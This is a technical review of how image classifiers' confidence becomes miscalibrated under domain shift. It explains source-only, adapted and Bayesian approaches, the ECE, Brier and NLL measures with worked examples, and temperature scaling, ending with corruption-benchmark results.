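# Calibration of image classifiers under distribution shift: source-only, adapted and Bayesian approaches

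## Confidence, calibration and visual domains

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one class from a fixed list, such as dog, cat and horse, or tumour and no tumour. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and they attach a probability to the class they pick. A classifier is calibrated if those probabilities match how often it is right. Developers usually check this on pictures similar to the training pictures. When users then run the classifier on different sorts of pictures, such as sketches instead of photographs, or tissue scans from a hospital that supplied no training data, the probabilities often no longer match how frequently it is right.

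### From an image to a confidence

A network turns an image into a probability in two stages. Most of its layers convert the pixels into a list of numbers, the features, which record whatever properties of the picture (textures, edges, parts of objects) helped to tell the training classes apart. The last layer then takes a weighted sum of the features for each class, $z = W h(x) + b$, where $h(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, and $W$ and $b$ hold the last layer's weights. The results are raw class scores called logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

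$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier picks the class with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is its confidence.

Suppose a network gives a photograph logits of 3 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for horse. Softmax converts these to about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the network predicts dog with 84% confidence. Doubling all three logits leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence to 98%. Two networks can therefore make exactly the same mistakes with very different confidences. Softmax guarantees only that the probabilities are positive and add up to one, so predictions made with 84% confidence need not be correct 84% of the time.

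Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that later work on image classifiers has mostly adopted. Take 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8. If the classifier is calibrated, about 80 of them are correct. Perfect calibration asks for this at every level of confidence:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

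Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. This condition applies to groups of predictions, because the prediction for a single image is either right or wrong and cannot show that a confidence of 80% was incorrect. It also does not require high accuracy. If half of a set of tissue patches contain tumour, a classifier that predicts tumour with 50% confidence for every patch is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which patches contain tumour.

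The definition concerns only the class that the classifier picks. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) illustrates calibration with a system that gives each of 1,000 patients a 0.1 probability of lung cancer, about 100 of whom should turn out to have it. In this example, the probability belongs to a class that the system would normally not pick. Of the two common measures, expected calibration error averages the gap between confidence and accuracy for the picked class only, while the Brier score uses the probabilities of all classes.

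In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that accurate networks had become badly calibrated. They compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), however, found that the newest classifiers of its time were among the best calibrated, notably those without convolutions (the sliding local filters that earlier image networks relied on). Calibration also worsened less in these networks when the images changed, though it did still worsen.

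### Source, target and the ways they differ

The probability in the formula above is taken over a joint distribution of images and labels, so the formula may hold for one distribution and fail for another. Research on domain adaptation studies this change of distribution and calls the two distributions the source domain and the target domain. The source domain supplies labelled images for training, and the target domain is where people use the classifier. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard setting, in which the target images come without labels.

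The swap can be brutal. Peng, Usman and colleagues (2017), in *VisDA*, trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on computer renderings of 12 kinds of object. It classified nearly 100% of held-out renderings correctly, and 28% of real photographs of the same kinds of object. The photographs were not especially hard, since the same network reached 87% on them when it trained on photographs. (All of these networks had started from weights learnt on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so the 28% is not even the score of a network new to real pictures.)

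Here $p$ is the source distribution, $q$ is the target distribution, $x$ is an image and $y$ is its label. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes ($q(x) \neq p(x)$), but the probability of each label given an image stays the same ($q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$). For example, laboratories stain tissue slides for microscopy, and the staining varies between hospitals. A patch of lymph node may come out darker in one hospital than in another, but the stain doesn't affect whether the patch contains tumour. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) cites earlier evidence that staining is the main source of variation between hospitals in such data.

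A classifier whose probabilities equalled $p(y \mid x)$ for every possible image would stay calibrated under any covariate shift. Calibration on the source domain is a much weaker property, because it only requires confidence to match average accuracy over the source images given that confidence. Suppose a wildlife classifier gives 80% confidence to a group of source photographs, half taken in daylight and half at night, and classifies 95% of the daylight shots and 65% of the night shots correctly. Its accuracy on the group is 80%, so it is calibrated at that confidence level. If it were then used with cameras that work only at night, its 80% predictions would be correct 65% of the time, even though $p(y \mid x)$ had not changed.

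Label shift is a change in class frequencies, $q(y) \neq p(y)$, while each class looks the same as before: $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. Camera traps, which a passing animal's heat or movement sets off, show how it comes about. One camera stands where deer are common and another where boar are, and a deer looks like a deer at both. Here the right probability for a given image does change, by Bayes' rule:

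$$q(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose deer and boar are equally common on the source cameras, and a classifier correctly gives a blurred shape an 80% probability of being a deer. At a site where boar outnumber deer nine to one, the odds that the same shape is a deer fall from 4:1 to 4:9, so the correct probability is about 31%.

The relation between images and labels can also change on its own, so that the same image should get a different label. For example, two eye clinics might grade retinal photographs for diabetic damage, with the second drawing the line between mild and moderate disease lower than the first. This kind of shift is the hardest to handle without target labels, because the second clinic's photographs may contain no information about its grading rule, however many are collected. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Moment Matching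 for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* that their basic method assumes the relation between images and labels will match across two domains once the image distributions match, and that this might not hold in practice.

Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change. The camera traps that Koh and colleagues describe differ in lighting, colour, angle, background and vegetation, and in how often each animal appears. In four of the eight classification tasks that Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, class frequencies change together with something else, such as the scanner, the patient population or the type of image. Wang and colleagues assume covariate shift alone because they consider it the more natural description of recognition tasks. This assumption is an approximation for datasets where class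 frequencies also change.

### What each approach may use

Developers build a source-only model using only labelled source images. They may hold back some of these images to correct the model's confidences after training, most simply by dividing all logits by a constant. This approach suits developers who don't know in advance which domain the classifier will be used in.

An adapted model is trained on the labelled source images and on unlabelled images from the target domain, a setting usually called unsupervised domain adaptation. Most methods are designed to make the features of source and target images hard to tell apart, and Wang and colleagues sort the recent ones into two groups. Moment matching reduces a measured distance between the two sets of features. Adversarial training adds a second network that predicts the domain from the features, and trains the first network to produce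 features that make this prediction fail. The gains in accuracy can be large. In the VisDA experiments, a moment-matching method called DAN raised AlexNet's accuracy on the real photographs from 28% to 52%.

Methods in this setting may not use target labels, even to choose a learning rate. Peng and colleagues, who organised the VisDA challenge, complained that many evaluations broke this rule, and supplied two target domains so that entrants could tune on one and test on the other. Source-free variants start from a trained source-only model and unlabelled target images, without access to the source images, as when a hospital releases a model but not its patients' scans.

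A last-layer Bayesian method uses the same data as a source-only model and learns something different from it. Ordinary training ends with one value for each weight. A Bayesian treatment keeps a probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior, which favours values that fit the training data $\mathcal{D}$ and agree with some prior assumption about them. To classify an image, it averages the predictions of many possible weight values $\theta$:

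$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[\, p(y \mid x, \theta) \,\right]$$

Computing the exact posterior of a neural network is infeasible, and even approximating it over all the weights can require a lot of computation. Last-layer methods therefore approximate the posterior over only the final weights, $W$ and $b$, and keep the features fixed. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, explain the hope behind Bayesian methods in general: settings of the weights that all fit the training data will give different predictions on unfamiliar inputs, so averaging those predictions will give low confidence. With fixed features, the predictions can differ only in how they weight the features, so if the features are misleading on a new domain, the error affects every setting of the last layer.

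The usual yardstick for calibration under shift is the deep ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks (typically five to ten).

An adapted model has information from target images that a source-only or last-layer Bayesian model lacks, so a better score does not by itself show that adaptation uses the same resources better. Adaptation also requires collecting the target images first and adapting again for each new target.

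### The datasets

A few datasets recur throughout this research.

- Office-Home, which Venkateswara and colleagues released, holds about 15,500 images of everyday objects in 65 classes and four domains: art, clipart, product pictures without a background, and ordinary photographs. Each domain can be the source for each of the other three, which makes 12 transfer tasks.
- VisDA-2017 goes from synthetic to real images in 12 classes. Its source is 152,397 renderings of 3D models. One target domain has 55,388 crops from the photographs of Microsoft COCO, and the other has 72,372 crops from frames of YouTube videos.
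- DomainNet, the dataset in the moment-matching paper of 2018, has 345 classes, about 0.6 million images and six domains: clipart, infographics, paintings, photographs, sketches, and quick drawings by players of an online game.
- WILDS is a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, some of them text or molecules and not images. Its Camelyon17 set has 455,954 small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, with or without tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital that is absent from training. Its iWildCam set has 203,029 camera-trap photographs of 182 species.
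- ImageNet-C comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, who applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C is the companion set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

The corrupted sets come closest to changing only the images, since every picture keeps its label and the class frequencies do not change. They are also the most artificial, and Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to synthetic changes may not carry over to shifts in real use.

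### Why confidence on a new domain matters

Guo and colleagues write that in automated health care, a diagnosis network should hand control to a human doctor when its confidence is low. This arrangement depends on calibration. Suppose a pathologist reviews every patch that a tumour classifier labels with less than 95% confidence, and the unreviewed patches have an average confidence of 98%. If the classifier is calibrated, about 20 of every 1,000 unreviewed patches will be misclassified, an error rate the hospital may have decided to accept.

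Suppose a second hospital, which uses a different stain, installs the same classifier and keeps the same rule. If only 85% of predictions above the confidence threshold are correct there, 1,000 such predictions include 150 errors, and the pathologist sees none of them. The hospital would not notice quickly, because the confidences look as high as they did at the first hospital. It would need labels for its own slides to find out that they are wrong. Too little confidence is also a problem, because it sends the pathologist patches that did not need review, but Seligmann and colleagues consider overconfidence arguably worse when people use confidence to decide which predictions to trust.

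## Measuring calibration: expected calibration error and the Brier score

Once the second hospital has labels for some of its slides, it can estimate how well calibrated the classifier is. Papers on calibration under shift mostly report one or more of expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL). These measures can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. This is most likely when accuracy and confidence change together, as they do when developers adapt a classifier to a new domain.

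### The three formulas

To compute ECE, researchers sort the $n$ test predictions by confidence into $M$ bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), compute each bin's accuracy and mean confidence, and average the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions fall in the top bin, with a mean confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 90%. The other 400 fall between 60% and 70%, with a mean confidence of 65% and an accuracy of 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.056, which some papers print as 5.6%.

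The Brier score needs no bins. It takes the whole list of probabilities for an image, subtracts the true answer, and squares:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

Here $y_{ik}$ is 1 if image $i$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. NLL uses only the probability of the true class, $y_i$:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{i,y_i}$$

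The network in the previous section gave a photograph probabilities of 84% for dog, 11% for cat and 4% for horse. If the photograph shows a dog, the prediction has a Brier score of 0.04 and an NLL of 0.17. If it shows a cat, they are 1.50 and about 2.2. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, but NLL has no upper limit: a probability of one in a million for the true class gives an NLL of 13.8.

A classifier that assigns equal probability to each of $K$ classes has a Brier score of $1 - 1/K$ and an NLL of $\log K$. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, trained a 101-layer network on photographs of house-number digits and tested it on rotated ones. It classified 47% of them correctly, nearly five times the rate expected by chance, with a Brier score of 0.94 and an NLL of 5.29. Equal probabilities for the ten digits would have scored better on both measures, at 0.90 and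 2.30.

Papers define the Brier score differently, which can change its value a lot. The formula above sums over classes, as does the one that Roschewitz and colleagues give. Wang and colleagues print a formula that divides by the number of classes, but their published scores must be sums, because they run from 0.39 to 0.91 on the 65 classes of Office-Home, where a class average could not exceed 2/65, or about 0.03. The same check shows that Kalampalikis and colleagues sum (an average over ten classes could not exceed 0.2), and so do Minderer and colleagues, who plot scores of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, study language models that grade answers as right or wrong, and use one squared error per answer, which is half the two-class sum.

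### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes several things, and a short derivation separates them. Let $f$ be the list of probabilities that a classifier gives to a random test image, and $Y$ the true label written as a list of zeros and a single one. Let $c = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f]$ be the actual class frequencies among all the images that receive the same list $f$. Inserting $c$ between $f$ and $Y$ gives

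$$\mathbb{E}\|f - Y\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|f - c\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|c - Y\|^2$$

The cross term $2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-c)\cdot(c-Y)]$ vanishes, because among images with the same $f$ the first factor is constant and the second averages to zero. The same step works with the class frequencies of the whole test set, $\bar{y} = \mathbb{E}[Y]$. It gives $\mathbb{E}\|Y - \bar{y}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|Y - c\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|c - \bar{y}\|^2$. Putting the two together:

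$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|f - c\|^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|c - \bar{y}\|^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|Y - \bar{y}\|^2}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}$$

The calibration term is zero only if every list of probabilities matches the class frequencies among the images that receive it. Resolution measures how well the classifier sorts images into groups with different class frequencies, and higher resolution lowers the score. Outcome uncertainty equals $1 - \sum_k \bar{y}_k^2$ and does not depend on the classifier. Forecasting researchers usually credit this three-term form to Murphy (1973). DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) used a two-term form, which combines resolution and outcome uncertainty into one term called refinement. A score is proper if a classifier gets its best expected result by reporting the true probabilities. Brier and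 NLL are proper, and ECE is not. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) credits Bröcker (2009) with proving that every proper score splits into calibration and refinement.

Under label shift, a classifier's Brier score can improve while its calibration gets worse, because outcome uncertainty depends on how common each class is. If half the patches at the first hospital contain tumour and a tenth of those at the second do, outcome uncertainty falls from 0.50 to 0.18. A difference between source and target Brier scores is therefore weak evidence of a change in calibration. Comparing two classifiers on the same target images avoids this problem, since outcome uncertainty is the same for both.

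### Two models in opposite orders

Researchers can also compute a Brier score for the predicted class alone, as the squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a correct prediction, or 0 for a wrong one. This score can conflict with expected calibration error. For example, model A could be 60% accurate and always 60% confident, while model B is 75% accurate and always 90% confident.

| | Model A | Model B |
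|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.15 |
| Calibration term, (confidence − accuracy)² | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Refinement term, accuracy × (1 − accuracy) | 0.24 | 0.1875 |
| Top-label Brier score | 0.24 | 0.21 |

B has a worse ECE than A but a better Brier score. Poor calibration adds 0.0225 to B's Brier score, but higher accuracy lowers it by 0.0525 relative to A's. B's constant confidence could rise to about 98% before its Brier score matched A's. If a paper reports only that a method lowered the Brier score, readers can't tell whether the method improved calibration or accuracy.

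Which model is better depends on how people use its confidences. Over 1,000 images, A makes 400 errors, as its confidences imply, while B makes 250, though its confidences imply only 100. B is better for anyone who ignores the confidences, but a pathologist who plans the day's checks around them might prefer A. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks from one family, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. They assigned a fixed penalty to each image passed to a human and a larger one to each mistake. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty as long as the system passed on no more than 70% of the images. This result may not hold on a new domain, where ECE gaps can be many times larger.

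The refinement term of the top-label Brier score, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks below that. A model that is right 30% of the time and always 30% confident therefore scores 0.21, the same as B and better than A. Accuracy below 50% is common after a hard shift, so the top-label score can often be misleading there. The Brier score over all classes does not have this problem. With ten classes, and the rest of the probability spread evenly and correctly over the other nine, A would score 0.62 and the 30% model 0.86.

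### What ECE leaves out

ECE only evaluates the probability of the predicted class. Suppose a classifier gives each photograph in a group a 60% probability of showing a dog, 30% a wolf and 10% a fox, but 60% of the photographs show dogs, 10% wolves and 30% foxes. The ECE is zero, although anyone relying on the wolf probabilities would expect three times as many wolves as there are. Class-wise ECE detects this error because it bins each class's probability separately and averages the gaps over classes, which here gives (0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.13. However, averaging over classes brings back the scale problem of the Brier score. On the 345 classes of DomainNet, class-wise ECE can never exceed 2/345, about 0.6%, so even very poor probabilities get a small value.

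Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. Suppose half the predictions in the 80% to 90% bin have 82% confidence and half have 88%. If the first group is right 90% of the time and the second 80% of the time, the bin's accuracy and mean confidence are both 85%. The bin then adds nothing to the binned ECE, even though confidence and accuracy differ by 8 points in each group.

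With unlimited data, merging bins never increases ECE, and a single bin reduces it to the absolute difference between overall accuracy and mean confidence. Afrin and Shihab prove that the true calibration error is never smaller than this difference. If a classifier is overconfident at every level of confidence, the gaps all have the same sign and don't cancel, so the true calibration error, the binned ECE and this difference are equal. On hard target domains where overconfidence is this uniform, ECE is mean confidence minus accuracy, and the choice of bins hardly affects its true value.

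A more serious weakness of ECE is that a useless classifier can score zero. For example, a classifier that predicts tumour with 50% confidence for every patch has an ECE of zero if half the patches contain tumour. A working classifier can also reach zero without changing any of its predictions. Suppose one is 97% confident on half its images and right on 95% of them, and 70% confident on the other half and right on 65%. Its ECE is 0.035. If its developers replace every confidence with the overall accuracy of 80%, the ECE falls to 0, but users can no longer tell which half is more likely to need checking. The top-label Brier score worsens from 0.139 to 0.16 because the confidences have lost their resolution.

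### Estimating ECE from a limited test set

Researchers estimate the accuracy in each bin from the images that fall in it, and the result depends on how they draw the bins. Wang and colleagues use 15 bins, as Guo and colleagues did before them. Equal-width bins are easy to read, but if a network gives most images more than 95% confidence, most of the images fall in the top bin and some of the other bins hold only a few. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions, and Minderer and colleagues use 100 of them.

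A small test set pushes ECE upwards. The measure takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance deviations in the two directions add up and never cancel. For a perfectly calibrated classifier of accuracy $a$, with $n_b$ images in a bin, the expected gap is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n_b}}$$

The table gives the estimated ECE to expect for a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences are all close to 80%, so the true value in every cell is zero.

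| Test images | 15 equal-mass bins | 100 equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.7% | 1.8% |

Medical test sets are often near the top of this table. Roschewitz and colleagues treat different mammography scanners as shifted domains, and one scanner supplied only 498 images. With 15 bins, that is about 33 images per bin, so few that even a perfectly calibrated classifier of this kind would have an ECE of 5 or 6%.

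The bias also depends on accuracy, which complicates comparisons between domains. With 20 images per bin, a perfectly calibrated classifier that is 95% accurate and 95% confident has an expected ECE of 3.6%. If its accuracy and confidence both fell to 60% on a new domain, its expected ECE would rise to 8.6%, even though it would still be perfectly calibrated.

Minderer and colleagues showed that this can reverse a finding. They took a family of convolutional networks, corrected each with temperature scaling, and measured ECE on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs using 15, 100 and 5,000 bins. In each case ECE and classification error lay close to a straight line, but whether the line rose or fell depended on the number of bins. With 5,000 bins (8 photographs each) the sampling bias swamped everything else. Their formula for the bias in a bin's squared gap shows why accuracy matters:

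$$\frac{1}{n_b}\bigl(\text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[C, A]\bigr)$$

where $A$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ is the confidence. A more accurate network usually has a smaller $\text{Var}[A]$, and its confidence follows its correctness more closely, so both effects reduce its bias.

Using fewer bins reduces sampling bias but increases cancellation within bins, so no number of bins removes both errors. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that, for the squared version of ECE, the binned estimator's statistical bias fades if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of samples. Even then, the estimator converges to the binned error, which is a weaker notion than the true calibration error.

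Debiased estimators subtract the part of each squared gap between confidence and accuracy that chance would produce. For example, in a bin of 20 images with a mean confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 70%, the squared gap is 0.01 and the estimated contribution of chance is 0.7 × 0.3/19, or about 0.011. Subtracting leaves about zero, so noise alone could explain a ten-point gap in a bin this small. Smoothed estimators drop the bins and estimate accuracy at each confidence from nearby predictions, giving closer ones more weight. Users must choose how wide a range of confidences to include, though Berta and colleagues credit Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) with a version that sets this automatically.

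Berta and colleagues instead define calibration error as the amount by which a classifier's loss would fall under the best possible recalibration of its outputs. For the Brier score, this is exactly the calibration term in the split above. No fixed proper score works for the absolute gaps that ECE uses, so they built one that changes with the prediction. In the simplest case, where each prediction is right or wrong, they fit a recalibration function on part of the labelled data, then check only whether it would raise or lower each confidence in the held-out rest. If it would lower the confidence, they record the confidence minus the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and if it would raise it, the outcome minus the confidence. The estimate is the average of these differences.

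For model B, a good recalibration function always lowers the 90% confidence, and the average of 0.9 minus the outcome is 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15, the correct ECE. If the function moves some confidences in the wrong direction, the expected estimate can only fall. V-ECE therefore underestimates the error on average, whereas binned ECE tends to overestimate it. Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on problems built from real classifiers, where the true error was known. It was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two outcomes and the most accurate of five for many classes. They also prove that no estimator can be unbiased, even in the simplest setting. All these repairs still need labelled images from the target domain.

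### The dispute over which measure to use

Wang and colleagues chose ECE as the measure for their recalibration method, TransCal, to minimise. Their main objection to the Brier score is that it conflates accuracy with calibration, which is the problem with models A and B. They add that it is insensitive to the probabilities of infrequent events, and that NLL may put too much weight on very small probabilities. They admit that ECE is not a proper score, but argue that temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes, so a method can't lower ECE by making predictions worse.

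This answer is sound, but it also weakens the complaint. Because temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted classes, accuracy can't distort a Brier comparison between two temperatures either. Only the calibration term of the Brier score changes. Dividing by $T$ can be reversed by multiplying by $T$, so two images have the same list of probabilities after scaling only if they did before. The groups of images and their class frequencies therefore stay the same, as do resolution and outcome uncertainty. When the best temperature lowered one adapted model's average Brier score on Office-Home from 0.568 to 0.493, the whole 0.075 drop came from better calibration. The complaint does apply when researchers compare different models, such as a source-only model with an adapted one.

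Other researchers, by contrast, worry more about classifiers that look good without being informative. Afrin and Shihab use Brier score and log loss (also called NLL) as their primary results and ECE as a secondary check, so that a constant predictor cannot appear strong just because its mean is right. Kalampalikis and colleagues likewise report accuracy, NLL and Brier score in the main text and put ECE, computed with several choices of bins, in an appendix.

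Proper scores can rank the same two models differently. If model B were always 95% confident, its top-label Brier score would be 0.23, still better than A's 0.24, but its top-label NLL would be 0.79, worse than A's 0.67. This also happens with real networks. Kalampalikis and colleagues compared ordinary training with a variant in which the last layer learns more slowly than the rest. On the corrupted photographs of CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training had the better Brier score (0.45 against 0.50) but the worse NLL (2.03 against 1.57). It was also more accurate (74% against 69%). A plausible explanation is that it was extremely confident in some of its mistakes, which NLL penalizes much more heavily than the Brier score does.

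Roschewitz and colleagues treat ECE and the Brier score as complementary and report both, which seems the sensible minimum, provided accuracy is reported too. Minderer and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts a model's Brier score from its classification error, and look at how far each model lies above or below it. A model below the line has better probabilities than its accuracy alone would suggest. This adjustment works because they have many models to fit the line to. A domain adaptation paper that compares five or six methods has too few points for that, so its readers have to look at ECE and accuracy together, or use an estimate of the calibration term.

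## Why source-trained classifiers become overconfident on new domains

A classifier trained on one domain and used on another is usually overconfident on the new domain, as its accuracy falls more than its confidence does. This happens because training leaves the network with large logits, and the last layer has no mechanism that lowers them when an image is unfamiliar.

### How training enlarges the logits

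Networks learn by reducing NLL on the training images. If the dog photograph from the earlier example, with logits of 3, 1 and 0, were a training image, doubling its logits would cut its NLL from 0.17 to 0.02. No finite logits bring the loss to zero, so training can keep lowering it by scaling up the logits of every image that the network classifies correctly.

Images that the network misclassifies push it toward lower confidence. If the photograph showed a cat, doubling the logits would raise its NLL from 2.17 to 4.02. But a large network eventually fits nearly all its training images, so hardly any errors remain to limit its confidence, even though it still makes errors on new images. Guo and colleagues gave this explanation after finding that ECE on CIFAR-100 grew with a network's depth and width. Late in the training of one 110-layer network, test error fell from 29% to 27% even as overfitting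 made its probabilities worse, as measured by NLL. ECE also grew when they weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, though they say they cannot claim that any of these factors causes miscalibration.

### Where an unfamiliar image lands

The last layer compares classes $j$ and $k$ through the difference between their logits, $(w_j - w_k)\cdot h(x) + b_j - b_k$. This difference is zero along a flat boundary, and such boundaries divide the feature space into regions, one for each class. A sketch whose features resemble no training photograph still falls in one of these regions. The classifier's confidence depends on where the sketch lies relative to the boundaries, not on its distance from the training images. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) gave images of letters from the NotMNIST dataset to networks trained on handwritten digits. Most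 of the methods they tested still produced highly confident predictions, even though no digit was the right answer.

A one-feature example shows why accuracy falls more than confidence on a new domain. Suppose a network separates dogs from cats by a single number $h$. In the source photographs, the two classes are equally common and $h$ is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +2 for dogs and −2 for cats. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a photograph shows a dog are $4h$. A network that has learnt this has an accuracy and a mean confidence of 97.7%.

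Suppose that in sketches the means stay the same but the standard deviation doubles. More animals fall on the wrong side of the boundary, so accuracy drops to 84%. The extra spread also puts many sketches far from the boundary, some on the wrong side. The network is nearly certain about all of these, so its mean confidence drops only to about 96%. The correct log-odds for a sketch are $h$, so the network's logits are four times too large.

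A shift can also weaken the feature. If the means moved to +1 and −1 and the standard deviation stayed at 1, accuracy would again be 84% and mean confidence would be about 92%, which is closer to the accuracy but still too high. Both shifts change the relation between the feature and the label. This can happen even under pure covariate shift, where the relation between the image and the label stays the same.

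### Temperature scaling

If the logits are too large by a constant factor, dividing by that factor corrects them. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for calibrating networks, does this with a single number $T$. Developers train the network, freeze it, and choose the $T$ that minimises NLL on held-out labelled images:

$$\min_{T>0}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}/T}}$$

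Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.94 at temperature $T = 1$ and 0.74 at $T = 2$. As $T$ grows, the probabilities approach equality, and as $T$ approaches zero, the confidence approaches 1. Dividing the logits by a positive $T$ preserves their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. Fitting $T$ is a convex problem in $1/T$, and a standard solver finds the answer in a fraction of a second.

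Temperature scaling works very well on new images from the source domain. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. When they gave each class its own scaling factor, the fitted factors were nearly equal. A full matrix of factors overfitted the held-out images and raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reported a drop from 4.2% to 1.1% for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10. In all of these tests, the held-out images and the test images come from the same distribution, which Guo and colleagues state as an assumption of the method.

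### Why the best temperature depends on accuracy

If a classifier has accuracy $a$, its average NLL splits into a part from correct predictions and a part from wrong ones:

$$L(T) = a\,L_{\text{correct}}(T) + (1-a)\,L_{\text{wrong}}(T)$$

The two parts want different temperatures. With $q_k$ for the probabilities after scaling, the loss on one image changes with $1/T$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d(1/T)}\bigl(-\log q_y\bigr) = \sum_k q_k z_k - z_y$$

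For a correct prediction, the true class's logit $z_y$ is the largest, so it exceeds the probability-weighted average logit and a lower temperature always reduces the loss. For a wrong prediction, $z_y is usually below that average (unless the true class came a close second), and a higher temperature reduces the loss. The best $T$ balances these effects over the whole set, making the average logit of the true class equal to the average probability-weighted logit, a condition that Guo and colleagues derive in their supplement.

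For a two-class network whose logits differ by 4 on every image, the balance condition requires confidence to equal accuracy $a$, which gives a temperature of $T = 4/\log\frac{a}{1-a}$.

| Accuracy | NLL at T = 1 | NLL at T = 2 | Best T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.23 | 1.36 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.53 | 2.89 |
| 70% | 1.22 | 0.73 | 4.72 |
| 60% | 1.62 | 0.93 | 9.87 |

Suppose the developers fit $T = 1.36$ on a source domain where the network is 95% accurate, and its accuracy on the target domain is 70%. If the logits still differ by 4, the network remains 95% confident and its ECE is 0.25. If the difference shrinks to 3, confidence falls to 90% and the ECE is 0.20. The source temperature would be right only if the difference shrank to 1.15. This can happen, so a source-fitted temperature is not always too small when target accuracy is lower, but the difference usually shrinks too little.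 Minderer and colleagues computed the best temperature for many networks at each severity of ImageNet-C, and for most of them it rose as the corruption got worse.

### The corruption experiments of 2019

Ovadia and colleagues established this pattern at scale. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested each on 80 corrupted versions of its test set (16 kinds of corruption at five intensities). They also tested deep ensembles of ten networks. They fitted temperatures on clean images only. The table gives the ECE at the median corrupted set and at the 75th percentile.

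| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

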